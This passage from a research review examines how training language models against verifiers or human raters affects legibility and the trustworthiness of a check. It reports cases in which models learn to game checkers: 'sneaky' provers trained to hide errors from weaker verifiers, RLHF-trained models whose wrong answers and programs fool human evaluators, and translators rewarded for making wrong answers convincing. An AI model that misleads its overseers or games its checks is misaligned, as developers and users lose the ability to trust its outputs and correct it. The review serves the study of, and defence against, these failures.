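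Their analysis also shows why spelling out more steps helps only if it makes each step sufficiently easier to check. If a person checks each of ten steps correctly 95% of the time, and the errors are independent, the chance of checking a correct solution without a mistake is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. Splitting the solution into 20 smaller steps raises this to 82% if the person's accuracy on each step rises to 99%, but lowers it to 36% if accuracy stays at 95%.

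The effect must extend beyond school mathematics to be more widely useful. In *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026) gave small models parts of the reasoning written by 12 larger ones and measured how often the small models could then finish the problem. On competition mathematics, reasoning that helped small models more was also easier for a small model to check. On graduate-level science questions, this relationship disappeared after they accounted for length. They suggest that checking science requires facts that small models don't know and can't work out from the text. A person without those facts would have the same difficulty, however clearly the model wrote.

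Finally, the 45-second test has to reflect how people would check solutions in practice. It favours text that is quick to judge, and someone with an hour and a calculator might be able to follow a solution that confused the contractors. The main study also used only mistakes that the prover had made while trying to be correct. The evidence on deliberately misleading solutions comes from the flawed pilot, where people became worse at spotting the sneaky prover's errors over successive rounds. They may have been tired, or the prover may have become better at hiding mistakes, which would mean that its ability to mislead carries over to people. Hammond and Adam-Day warn of this risk, because these games train a powerful model to mislead a weaker one.

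## Checkable by a weaker model, readable by a person

The original prover-verifier game for written solutions kept them legible but sacrificed about half the accuracy gain, a loss called the legibility tax. Newer methods try to avoid this loss, but researchers have tested them almost entirely with other models as readers, rather than people.

### Four properties of an answer

An answer is correct if it is true. It is checkable if a given verifier accepts it and would reject incorrect alternatives. It is readable if a person can easily tell whether it is correct. It is faithful if its explanation describes how the model reached the answer. An answer can have any of these properties and lack another.

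| Has | Lacks | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness | Checkability | An angle of 45°, when the verifier accepts only the text "π/4" |
| Checkability | Readability | The first Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis, with 17 million lines |
| Readability | Faithfulness | A clear calculation whose steps the model found after settling on the result |
| Faithfulness | Correctness | A program's full record of its own steps, when one step uses the wrong formula |

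*Tracing the thoughts of a large language model*, a post about Anthropic's model Claude, describes a real case of unfaithful calculation, in which Claude settled on the final number in a mathematics example and then found steps that led to it. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020) contrasts faithfulness with plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people. It warns that when explanations have legal consequences, a plausible but unfaithful one may be the worst case.

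People don't always need a faithful explanation. Zhang and colleagues, who analyse human review as an interactive proof, point out that a user can check a claim without knowing how the model arrived at it. In their example, an organizer checks a conference schedule against one of its requirements, chosen at random. If the schedule must meet 20 requirements and breaks one, each check has a 5% chance of finding the conflict, regardless of the model's stated reasoning. Faithfulness matters more to someone who reads the reasoning to find out what the model is doing, for example to catch harmful plans.

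Readability and faithfulness are both hard to measure. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) proposes that a language model, calibrated against human ratings, should score from 0 to 4 how well a person could follow the reasoning unaided. It also notes that AI developers define legibility differently. Researchers can't observe a model's decision process directly, so they test faithfulness indirectly. According to *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), the conclusions can vary across tasks and models.

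### A separate model for the explanation

In *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, Kim and Lee (2026) first train a solver only to get correct answers, then train a separate translator model to rewrite the solver's solutions in a form that a smaller verifier can check. As in the original game, the translator has two roles. In the faithful role, it must keep the solver's answer. In the sneaky role, it sees the correct answer and must argue for a different one. The translator and the verifier train in turn for eight rounds.

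The table shows accuracy on 1,024 school mathematics problems.

| System | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Llama 2 before training | 9.6% |
| Trained solver | 57.0% |
| Trained solver plus translator | 56.9% |
| Kim and Lee's version of the ordinary game | 22.3% |

Translation barely reduces accuracy because the translator's instructions include the solver's final answer, which the translator only has to copy. It did so 99.8% of the time.

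The 22.3% probably makes the ordinary game look worse than it is. In the original study, the game reached about 60% accuracy, compared with 80% for training on correctness alone. Kim and Lee used different models, changed the training method and stopped their version after four rounds. Their prover also had to write its explanation straight away, while the translator started from a finished solution. Kim and Lee acknowledge that this may have caused part of the legibility tax. If so, letting an ordinary prover reason in private before it writes might recover some of the lost accuracy without a separate translator.

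Kim and Lee did not test whether people find the translations easier to check, and their sample outputs leave some doubt. In one problem, a library lent 42 books yesterday and three times as many today, for a total of 168. Before training, the faithful translator was wordy but included the sum 42 + 126 = 168. After eight rounds, it worked out 42 and 126, then answered 168 without showing the addition. The trained sneaky translator wrote the same two steps and answered 126. Training had removed the one step that would help a reader tell which solution was right. This is a single example, but Kim and Lee say the faithful translations generally became shorter and more structured, so others may have lost useful steps too.

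### When the solver is wrong

The trained solver gets 43% of the test problems wrong, and the faithful translator has to keep those wrong answers too. Before training, the solver answered 126 to the library problem, and a faithful translator given that solution would have to argue for the same wrong answer as the sneaky one. Kim and Lee point out in their proof that both roles then amount to tricking the verifier.

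This does no harm in their theory, where the verifier scores every wrong answer 0 however well the translator argues for it. But a real verifier makes mistakes, and a translator rewarded for convincing it would learn to make the solver's errors look right.

The reward that Kim and Lee used in practice reduces this incentive without removing it. For each solution, the translator makes four attempts, and the researchers measure each attempt's score in standard deviations from the average of the four. When the solver is wrong, the rewards are:

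- −2 for changing the answer
- −2 for keeping the answer and scoring at or below average
- minus the attempt's lead over the average, for keeping the answer and scoring above it

With four attempts, the lead can't exceed about 1.7, so even the most convincing argument for a wrong answer gets a better reward than an unconvincing one. The best reward goes to an argument that is barely above average, but the translator still gains nothing by making the solver's mistake easy to see.

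A clear translation is not evidence that the answer is right. Even if the translator could detect a mistake, it would have to repeat the wrong answer, and its reward doesn't encourage it to warn the reader. The reader has to check the steps or rely on the verifier's score.

Kim and Lee also use "faithful" in a narrow sense. The translator is instructed to keep the solver's reasoning, but the reward checks only that the final answers match. A translation could reach the solver's answer by entirely different steps and still count as faithful. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* illustrates plausibility with no guarantee of faithfulness using a similar setup, in which a separate component writes the explanation afterwards.

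### Taking turns with a weaker model

In tandem training, the weaker model writes part of each solution instead of scoring it. *Tandem Training for Language Models* (West, Anderson and colleagues, 2025) pairs a "senior" model, which is trained, with a "junior" model, which stays fixed. A coin toss determines which model writes each word, and both continue from the same text. Training reinforces the attempts that end in a correct answer. An attempt is likely to fail if the senior writes something the junior can't continue, so training favours text that the junior can follow. After training, the senior writes solutions without the junior.

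The researchers used school mathematics problems and versions of Llama 2 for both models. They could not measure intelligibility directly, so they chose pairs of models whose language or notation visibly differed and recorded how quickly the senior model stopped using its own.

| Difference between the models | What the senior stopped using | Training updates needed |
|---|---|---|
| Skill | A special notation for calculations | 20 |
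| Skill and language | The same notation | 20 |
| | English | 50 for three languages, 80 for Bulgarian |
| Language only | Its original language | Usually 20 |

In the first setting, the share of the senior's answers that repeated each calculation in double angle brackets fell from 99% to 0%. The share stayed at 99% when the researchers trained the senior alone by the same method, so taking turns caused the change. But the brackets are only a minor obstacle for a human reader, so their disappearance is weak evidence that the solutions became much easier to understand.

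The senior's accuracy fell from 39% to about 30%, still above the junior's 24%. West and colleagues attribute the drop mainly to their simple training method, which discarded failed attempts and so gradually favoured easier problems. Accuracy also fell when the senior trained alone, from 40% to 34%. In a later experiment, the senior also learned from failures, and the junior's words counted for less. Accuracy stayed around 40% and the notation still disappeared, so removing at least this kind of jargon did not require a loss of accuracy.

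*Beyond Correctness* uses a single handover instead of many. It cuts off the policy's reasoning at a random point, 30 to 90% of the way through, and adds a reward if a smaller model can finish it correctly. A Qwen model trained this way scored 77.0% on MATH-500, compared with 76.2% for training on correct answers alone. A Llama model scored lower with the added reward than without it, 45.0% compared with 50.0%, but scored higher under a majority vote over 64 answers. The reward has a loophole, because reasoning that states the answer early is easy to finish even if it explains nothing.

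### Which models' reasoning helps weaker ones

Kim and Lee, West and colleagues and *Beyond Correctness* all try to change how a model writes. Roytburg and colleagues measured how useful existing models' reasoning already is to weaker ones. They collected 84,396 pieces of reasoning from 12 open models on competition mathematics, graduate-level science and law-school logic problems. They used five measures:

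- **Length:** the number of tokens or steps.
- **Redundancy:** the share of steps that nearly repeat an earlier one.
- **Backtracking:** the number of steps that abandon or reverse an approach.
- **First-order transfer utility:** the average accuracy of two small models when they receive longer and longer portions of the reasoning.
- **Second-order transfer utility:** how evenly the points at which the small models first succeed are distributed along the reasoning.

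The table shows seven of the 12 models. For length, rank 1 is the shortest, and for first-order transfer utility, rank 1 is the most useful to the small models.

| Model | Accuracy | Length rank | First-order transfer rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 81% | 4 | 11 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 76% | 5 | 9 |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 70% | 10 | 1 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 70% | 11 | 3 |
| Magistral Small | 62% | 2 | 12 |
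| OpenReasoning-32B | 58% | 12 | 2 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 49% | 1 | 7 |

Accuracy is a poor predictor of how useful a model's reasoning will be to a weaker one. Roytburg and colleagues conclude that the most accurate models rank lowest for transfer. GPT-OSS-120B does rank low, but Kimi-K2 and DeepSeek-R1, also among the four most accurate models, rank first and third. They report a correlation of −0.39 between accuracy and first-order transfer. The correlation is only about −0.17 when calculated from the overall ranks of the 12 models, which is too weak to distinguish from chance with so few models.

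Length is a better predictor, with a correlation of 0.68. Longer reasoning tends to help small models more, probably because it leaves fewer steps for them to fill in. But the transfer ranking remained fairly similar after the researchers adjusted for length, so length isn't the only factor.

Low transfer can matter for oversight. Roytburg and colleagues had a small model look for wrong solutions to mathematics problems that most of the 12 models had failed. Its F1 score was 0.85 on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning and 0.80 on Kimi-K2's, but only 0.47 on GPT-OSS-120B's.

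### Do people find the same reasoning clear?

DeepSeek-R1 ranks third for helping small models, but people may find its reasoning hard to follow. In *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?*, Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2025) trained four smaller models on different kinds of reasoning about questions involving dates and events. Three of the four became most accurate when they learned from R1's full reasoning. The researchers then asked 100 people to rate the reasoning, 25 for each kind. When asked whether they could follow every step without confusion, people gave R1's reasoning an average of 3.46 out of 5, summaries of it 4.54, and short explanations generated by a program 4.84. The program's explanations were among the least useful for training.

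Pal, Bau and Singh (2026), in *Do explanations generalize across large reasoning models?*, found signs of the opposite relationship. They gave one model's reasoning to other models and measured how often all of them reached the same answer. Fifteen researchers in computing or healthcare then rated explanations produced in four ways, and those that led to more agreement between models also got better ratings. The study compared only four kinds of explanation, so this evidence is suggestive at best.

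Pal and colleagues also counted models as agreeing when they gave the same wrong answer. On medical calculations, sharing an explanation raised agreement between models from 25% to as much as 66%, partly because flawed explanations led several models to the same mistake.

In both studies, people judged how clear the reasoning seemed. In the original prover-verifier study, people judged whether each solution was correct, which is a better test of legibility because a wrong solution can seem clear.

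### The weaker model's quirks

Each method relies on particular weak models, whose quirks could affect what the stronger model writes. The missing addition in the library problem from Kim and Lee's game may be an example, because a verifier that judges the final answer without following every step doesn't need it. Comparing the outputs of translators trained against different verifiers would test this. Kim and Lee tried a smaller verifier only briefly and saw little improvement in legibility.

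Tandem training gives the clearest evidence that a weaker model's characteristics can carry over to a stronger one. When the junior model received its instructions in Bulgarian, the senior began answering English questions in Bulgarian. West and colleagues wanted this adaptation, but it has the same drawback as the Chinese answers in the arithmetic experiment by Egashira and colleagues.

The researchers did not measure whether the senior also picked up the junior's mistakes. It could have, because in the main experiments it learned from the junior's words as well as its own. Giving the junior's words less weight should reduce this risk. The better accuracy in the later experiment doesn't settle this, because they introduced learning from failures at the same time.

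Research on chess has measured adaptation to a weak player's errors more directly. Tandem training began with *Designing Skill-Compatible AI* (Hamade, McIlroy-Young and colleagues, 2024), which built chess programs to share a side with a weak player. A coin toss decided which of them made each move. The best program took about 66% of the points against a team that paired a copy of the same weak player with a much stronger program, although it took only 14% against the stronger program when the two played alone. The new programs also drew larger mistakes from the opposing team's weak player, so learning a weak player's habits helped them exploit it as well as support it.

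*Beyond Correctness* comes closest to measuring this influence in language models. When only the smaller model that finished the reasoning changed, the trained model's accuracy on MATH-500 ranged from 74.0% with a Llama model to 77.6% with a small Qwen model. The choice of smaller model matters, but the paper doesn't examine which habits the trained model acquired.

Roytburg and colleagues didn't train any model on their measure, so the small models' quirks could distort only the rankings. To check for this, they compared the first-order transfer rankings from their two small models and found a correlation of 0.90. A third, somewhat larger model gave similar rankings. Quirks peculiar to one small model are therefore unlikely to explain the results, but this check can't detect quirks that all three share. Roytburg and colleagues suggest using transfer utility as a training reward, which would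 reward a policy for exploiting any such quirks.

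## What passing a check says about an output

Users often have only a checker's verdict, such as a grader's mark or a passed test, by which to judge a model's output. The usual argument that an accepted output is probably right depends on the checker having been accurate in tests and on the output coming from the same kind of source as the test outputs. Training against the checker undermines the second condition, because the model learns to produce whatever the checker accepts, including wrong outputs.

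### The missing premise

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) describes a language-model judge by the share of correct answers it accepts and the share of wrong answers it rejects. Developers estimate both rates on a calibration set, a sample of answers that people have also marked. They can apply these rates to another model's outputs only if the rates stay stable, as *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) points out.

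Suppose 600 of a model's 1,000 outputs are correct. At first the checker accepts 95% of the correct outputs and 10% of the wrong ones. Training then raises the share of wrong outputs the checker accepts to 80% and changes nothing else.

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Correct outputs accepted | 570 of 600 | 570 of 600 |
| Wrong outputs accepted | 40 of 400 | 320 of 400 |
| Share of all outputs accepted | 61% | 89% |
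| Correct share of accepted outputs | 93% | 64% |

The model is no better or worse than before, but someone who remembers the checker's test results will still expect 93% of accepted outputs to be correct.

The checker has become almost useless, which is easiest to see in odds. If p is the share of outputs that are correct, s the share of correct outputs the checker accepts and f the share of wrong ones it accepts, then

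odds that an accepted output is correct = p/(1 − p) × s/f

Without a check, the odds that an output is correct are 1.5 to 1. Before training, correct outputs pass 9.5 times as often as incorrect ones (s/f = 9.5), so a pass raises the odds to about 14 to 1. After training, s/f is only 1.19, so a pass raises the odds to 1.8 to 1, which increases a reader's confidence from 60% to 64%.

Old error rates can also mislead a developer who tries to correct for the checker's mistakes. The accepted share a equals ps + (1 − p)f, so the model's true accuracy is

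p = (a − f) / (s − f)

With the rates from before training, the formula gives (0.89 − 0.10) / (0.95 − 0.10), or 93%, so the developer would conclude that accuracy had risen from 60% to 93%. With the new rates, it gives the right answer, (0.89 − 0.80) / (0.95 − 0.80) = 60%.

The training record can't show which set of rates applies. Moya and colleagues prove this by imagining two training runs with the same prompts, verifier and random choices that differ only in which outputs are correct. Neither the verifier nor the training algorithm has access to that difference, so both runs produce the same outputs and rewards at every step. A rise in acceptance from 61% to 89% could therefore mean real improvement or none.

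The jump from 10% to 80% is invented, but real error rates can also rise sharply. Gupta and Joshi cite a verifier that, without an answer key, accepted 32% of a weak model's wrong answers but 83% of a stronger model's. They add that nobody has directly measured, during reinforcement learning, how much tests on fixed outputs understate the errors a policy can exploit.

Testing a weak verifier before training may reveal little about how reliable its judgements will be later. In Mahmoud and colleagues' study of medical and science rubrics, the weak verifier wrongly credited a criterion in 10% of its medical judgements and 20% of its science judgements on the untrained model's answers. By the end of training, the reference models rejected most of the credit it had newly given. The early figures cover all judgements and the later result covers only new credit, so they are not directly comparable,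 but a developer who saw only the early figures would not have expected the later result.

The premise can also fail harmlessly. In one experiment in *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026), the verifier's errors lowered its scores more than they harmed the policy, so the trained policy was better than its reward suggested. A change in the source of outputs matters most when it leads to more wrong ones that the checker accepts.

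### When the checker is a person

Human approval can lose its value in the same way. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether training on human preferences makes people worse at judging a model's answers. The experiments used small models from that period and two tasks with known answers. In one, a Llama 2 model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. In the other, a DeepSeek model wrote programs.

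The researchers trained the question-answering model with two different reward models. One had learned from general preferences on a public chatbot site, and the other from people's judgements of arguments about such passages. A program earned reward if it passed the two easiest tests for its problem. They chose this rule because people in a pilot study had mostly checked programs with a few simple tests.

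Thirty-five people judged the answers. They could read the passage and had three minutes for each question. Ten students with programming experience judged the programs. They had ten minutes for each one and could run their own tests. Both groups earned more for correct judgements, and neither group knew whether an output came from the trained or the untrained model.

| Task and reward | Change in approval | Judgements that were wrong | Wrong outputs approved |
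|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, general reward | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Questions, task-specific reward | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programs | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The models' true accuracy barely changed. The last column covers only problems that both the trained and untrained models got wrong, so a change in the problems can't explain the rise. With the task-specific reward, people did worse than chance.

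The trained models' arguments were more consistent, and the evidence they made up was more believable. Their wrong programs were harder to read and could pass every test an evaluator wrote. In one example, such a program passed only 27% of the full test set, while the untrained model's program passed 58% but was easier to recognize as wrong. Evaluators spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs, so carelessness probably doesn't explain why they missed the errors.

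A later attempt to reproduce part of the study failed. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll argue that errors in the training setup caused much of the effect. The code cut the passages so short that, by GPT-4o's estimate, 86 to 88% of them no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The reward model never received the passage. The policy therefore had little chance to learn to answer correctly, and the reward model could judge only how plausible an argument sounded.

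Chandna and colleagues gave both models the full passages and switched to the newer Llama 3.1. With the general reward, accuracy now rose from 49% to 72%. When they shortened the passages again but kept Llama 3.1, accuracy stayed close to chance, though it no longer fell as the reward rose. They reran only this setting, out of three, and did not repeat the human study. For the programming task, they found that the experiment's code had cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited the length of programs, which may have encouraged dense code.

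In the version of the critique posted on the forum LessWrong, Wen and colleagues replied that popular training software often shortens texts. They had withheld the passage from the reward model to imitate people who don't have time to check a long article.

The critique seriously weakens the claim that ordinary training has this effect, but it doesn't undermine the human measurements. People did approve many more wrong answers from a model that had learned to argue without being able to find the answer. Their check was weak too, because they had three minutes and the passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, which would take most people around 15 minutes to read. Like the contractors who had 45 seconds to judge each solution in the prover-verifier study, these evaluators had to rely partly on how an answer read. The study is therefore good evidence of what can happen when a verifier lacks the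 facts that decide the answer, but we can learn little from it about how often developers train models that way.

### Length, tone and displayed reasoning

Training against a quality judge often makes answers longer, which can also affect how much users trust them. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024), 301 people read a model's explanations and estimated the chance that each answer was right. Part of the study varied the length of the explanations. Some stated only how sure the model was, in about nine words. Short ones gave a reason in 24 to 34 words, and long ones used 64 to 115.

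People were more confident in an answer when it came with a short explanation than without one, and most confident when the explanation was long. But they were no better at telling right answers from wrong. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, they scored 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 without any. The models' internal probabilities scored about 0.75 to 0.78 on the same kind of measure, so the explanations didn't convey information that the models contained. When the researchers kept only the cases where the stated certainty matched the internal probability, people's scores improved.

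Later experiments suggest that the presence of reasoning matters more than its length. In *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge* (Chen, Gao and Liang, 2025), 752 people decide which job candidates to hire with an AI system's advice. In the second half, the researchers also gave them a rating of each candidate's personality and told them that the AI did not have it. People agreed with the AI 77.3% of the time when they saw no reasoning, 81.3% with brief reasoning and 81.7% with extensive reasoning. The personality rating raised their accuracy by 18.2 points when they saw no reasoning, but by only 15.0 points when they saw extensive reasoning. These effects are small, but they occurred even though people knew the AI did not have the rating.

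*Personalized to Persuade* (2026) also found that the length of a chatbot's answers did not predict how much they persuaded people, although the study did not vary length independently. In a small experiment reported in *Not Too Short, Not Too Long* (Friedman, Wang and colleagues, 2026), 24 people caught an estimated 54% of errors in medium-length answers, 25% in short ones and 31% in long ones. Only seven of the 15 answers were wrong, two or three at each length, so differences between the questions could easily explain the result.

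Displayed reasoning can also be useful. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) had 125 people each judge eight AI answers to hard science and mathematics problems. Half of the answers were wrong.

| Shown with the answer | Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60% | 54% |
| The model's full reasoning | 75% | 54% |
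| A summary of that reasoning | 66% | 51% |
| An argument for the answer | 74% | 58% |
| Arguments for and against | 68% | 47% |

In the study by Palod and colleagues, people who saw the full reasoning accepted more correct answers and no more wrong ones. That doesn't support the paper's conclusion that reasoning persuades people whether or not the answer is right. The one-sided argument fits the conclusion better, because people who saw it accepted more of both. Those who saw arguments for and against accepted wrong answers least often, but each group judged only about 100 wrong answers, so a gap of seven points could be chance.

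The form of an explanation also affects which errors people notice. In *Critical or Compliant?* (2025), Park, Deng and colleagues gave each of 800 people one explanation of a moral judgement about a pictured scene. Most of the explanations had a planted flaw. People reported an error in 69% of explanations with a contradiction and 66% of those with invented details, but in only 39% of those with a missing step. They also reported errors in 16% of sound explanations, so some of the 39% were probably guesses. Confident wording made people less likely to notice flaws, but it did not change how much they agreed with the judgement or trusted the system.

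If a verifier overlooks missing steps, as the one in Kim and Lee's translation game may have done, people are likely to overlook many of them too. A length penalty can backfire if it makes answers sound more certain, as it did for Lamparth and colleagues.

In *AI Knows Best?* (2025), explaining the reasoning in writing made people more likely to follow an AI's wrong suggestions about tutoring, but highlighting the relevant text had no notable effect. Unlike highlighting, which only points readers to the evidence, written reasoning also gives them a conclusion.

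### When polish stops signalling quality

Besides trusting wrong outputs too much, readers may learn that polish is no longer a sign of quality and begin to discount good outputs. In the example with 1,000 outputs, someone who uses an output only if it is at least 90% likely to be right could use all 610 accepted outputs before training. After training, an accepted output is right only 64% of the time, so a well-informed person with the same threshold would use none of them and lose 570 correct ones.

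The best evidence for this second harm comes from job applications. Writing a letter for a particular job used to take effort, and able workers were more likely to make that effort. Language models let everyone produce such letters with little effort. Training against a verifier didn't cause this, since nobody trained these models against employers, but the effect on the reader is similar.

Galdin and Silbert (2025), in *Making Talk Cheap*, studied applications on Freelancer.com. Before language models arrived, employers would pay considerably more for workers with customized applications, but afterwards they would not. The researchers then simulated a market in which written applications reveal nothing about ability. Employers in the simulation hired the most able fifth of workers 19% less often than in the earlier market, and the least able fifth 14% more often. The change in what employers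 would pay comes from real data, but the hiring figures depend on the researchers' model and its assumption that applications reveal nothing about ability.

Cui, Dias and Ye (2025), in *Signaling in the Age of AI*, studied a tool that wrote cover letters for some workers on a large job platform. Those workers' letters matched the job posts better. But after the tool was introduced, the correlation between how well a letter matched the post and whether the employer replied fell by 52%, and it fell further for experienced employers. Employers began to rely more on workers' past jobs, which the tool could not improve.

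We don't yet know whether users discount polished AI answers in the same way. The experiments on explanations were short, so people had little chance to learn from their mistakes. Over months of use, a person might come to distrust long, confident answers and start to reject good ones.

### A checker held out of training

Like the employers, developers can use evidence that the writer has not learned to produce. *No Free Checker* (2026), a survey of verifiers for robots, recommends scoring each attempt twice, once with the training verifier and once with a panel of verifiers not used in the policy's training. The policy should do well on both if it has really improved, but fail the second if it has only learned to satisfy its training verifier. The second score restores part of the missing premise, because training has not selected outputs for the panel's particular errors.

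How much a second checker helps depends on whether it makes the same mistakes as the first. Suppose it also accepts 95% of correct outputs and 10% of wrong ones, and its errors are unrelated to the first checker's. Of the 890 outputs the first checker accepts after training, the second would accept about 542 correct ones and 32 wrong ones, so 94% of the outputs that pass both would be correct. If the second checker shares many of the first's errors and accepts half of the 320 wrong outputs, only 77% would be correct.

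Language-model judges share many errors. Gupta and Joshi cite a finding that nine leading judges together are worth only about two independent votes, so a different kind of check, such as running a program or consulting a source, should add more than another judge. Another option is to reword the outputs and score them again. In a study Gupta and Joshi cite, researchers did this with a policy trained against a model that scores individual reasoning steps. The policy lost 43% of its gain in reward, so that part of the gain evidently depended on wording.

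A held-out checker also becomes less reliable if developers repeatedly use it to choose the best-scoring version of a model, because they are then selecting for outputs it wrongly passes as well as for good ones. *No Free Checker* notes that a margin of error from a calibration sample holds only while later outputs come from the same pool, so the checker's accuracy needs to be measured again when the pool changes.

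### Spot checks by people

Checking a sample of new outputs by hand replaces the old error rates with current ones. If people grade 100 of the outputs that pass the check after training, they should find 64 correct, give or take ten. Even this small sample would rule out the 93% accuracy implied by the old rates.

This works only if people judge the sample well. Suppose they approve 95% of the correct outputs and 70% of the wrong ones, about the rate Wen and colleagues found after training with the general reward. They would approve 86 of the 100 outputs, so the problem would look much smaller than it is. Wen and colleagues warn that developers who rely on spot checks can be misled too.

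*From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) explains that error rates calculated from imperfect human labels measure a judge's agreement with people rather than with the truth. Researchers can correct for this if they know how often people err. The correction assumes that, among outputs that are equally correct, the judge's errors are unrelated to people's errors. A persuasive false argument can violate this assumption by fooling both.

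People do better when they work something out for themselves. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), participants who saw a model's two most likely answers improved on questions the model had got right but not on those it had got wrong. This imbalance did not appear when participants answered parts of a question without seeing the model's answers. People are also good at catching faults that are easy to see, as when they preferred the untrained image model's pictures. To check a long argument or program properly, they need known answers or enough time.

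### Naming the verifier used in training

When a developer publishes which verifier it trained a model against, readers know which scores to discount. A high score from that verifier is weak evidence that an output is right, but a different kind of checker may still give useful evidence. Without this disclosure, outsiders can't know whether the checker they choose was held out from training.

Studies should report a verifier's settings as well as its name, because the settings can matter as much. Gupta and Joshi cite an audit of mathematics checkers in which four configurations accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the same correct answers written in different ways. Two configurations of one program gave different verdicts on about half of them. Gupta and Joshi propose a reporting protocol to make studies comparable. For someone deciding whether to trust an output, the most useful entry would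 be the verifier's error rates on the trained model's own outputs, measured against a separate reference judgement.

### Checks that cannot accept a wrong result

If a check never accepts a wrong result, f is zero and every accepted output is correct, however long the model trained against it. The trust argument then holds without the premise about where the output came from. Multiplying the proposed factors of a number is such a check for a factorization. A proof assistant comes close for mathematical proofs.

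Passing a check guarantees only what the check tests. For formal mathematics, Gupta and Joshi cite an audit of five benchmarks that reported 4,833 problems, including statements too empty to test anything and others that nobody could prove. A valid proof of an empty statement passes the check but is weak evidence of the model's ability. Most everyday requests have no check of this kind.

A checker with no known false positives may still produce them. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) tested verifiers on generated answers and warns that a false-positive rate of zero applies only to the answers tested. Even if a checker rejects 300 out of 300 randomly chosen wrong answers, it may still accept about 1% of similar ones, and training can lead a model to produce answers unlike those in the test. One mathematics checker that Gupta and Joshi describe accepts answers that are off by one whenever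 the correct answer is 10,000 or more. A test that used only problems with smaller answers would miss this error.
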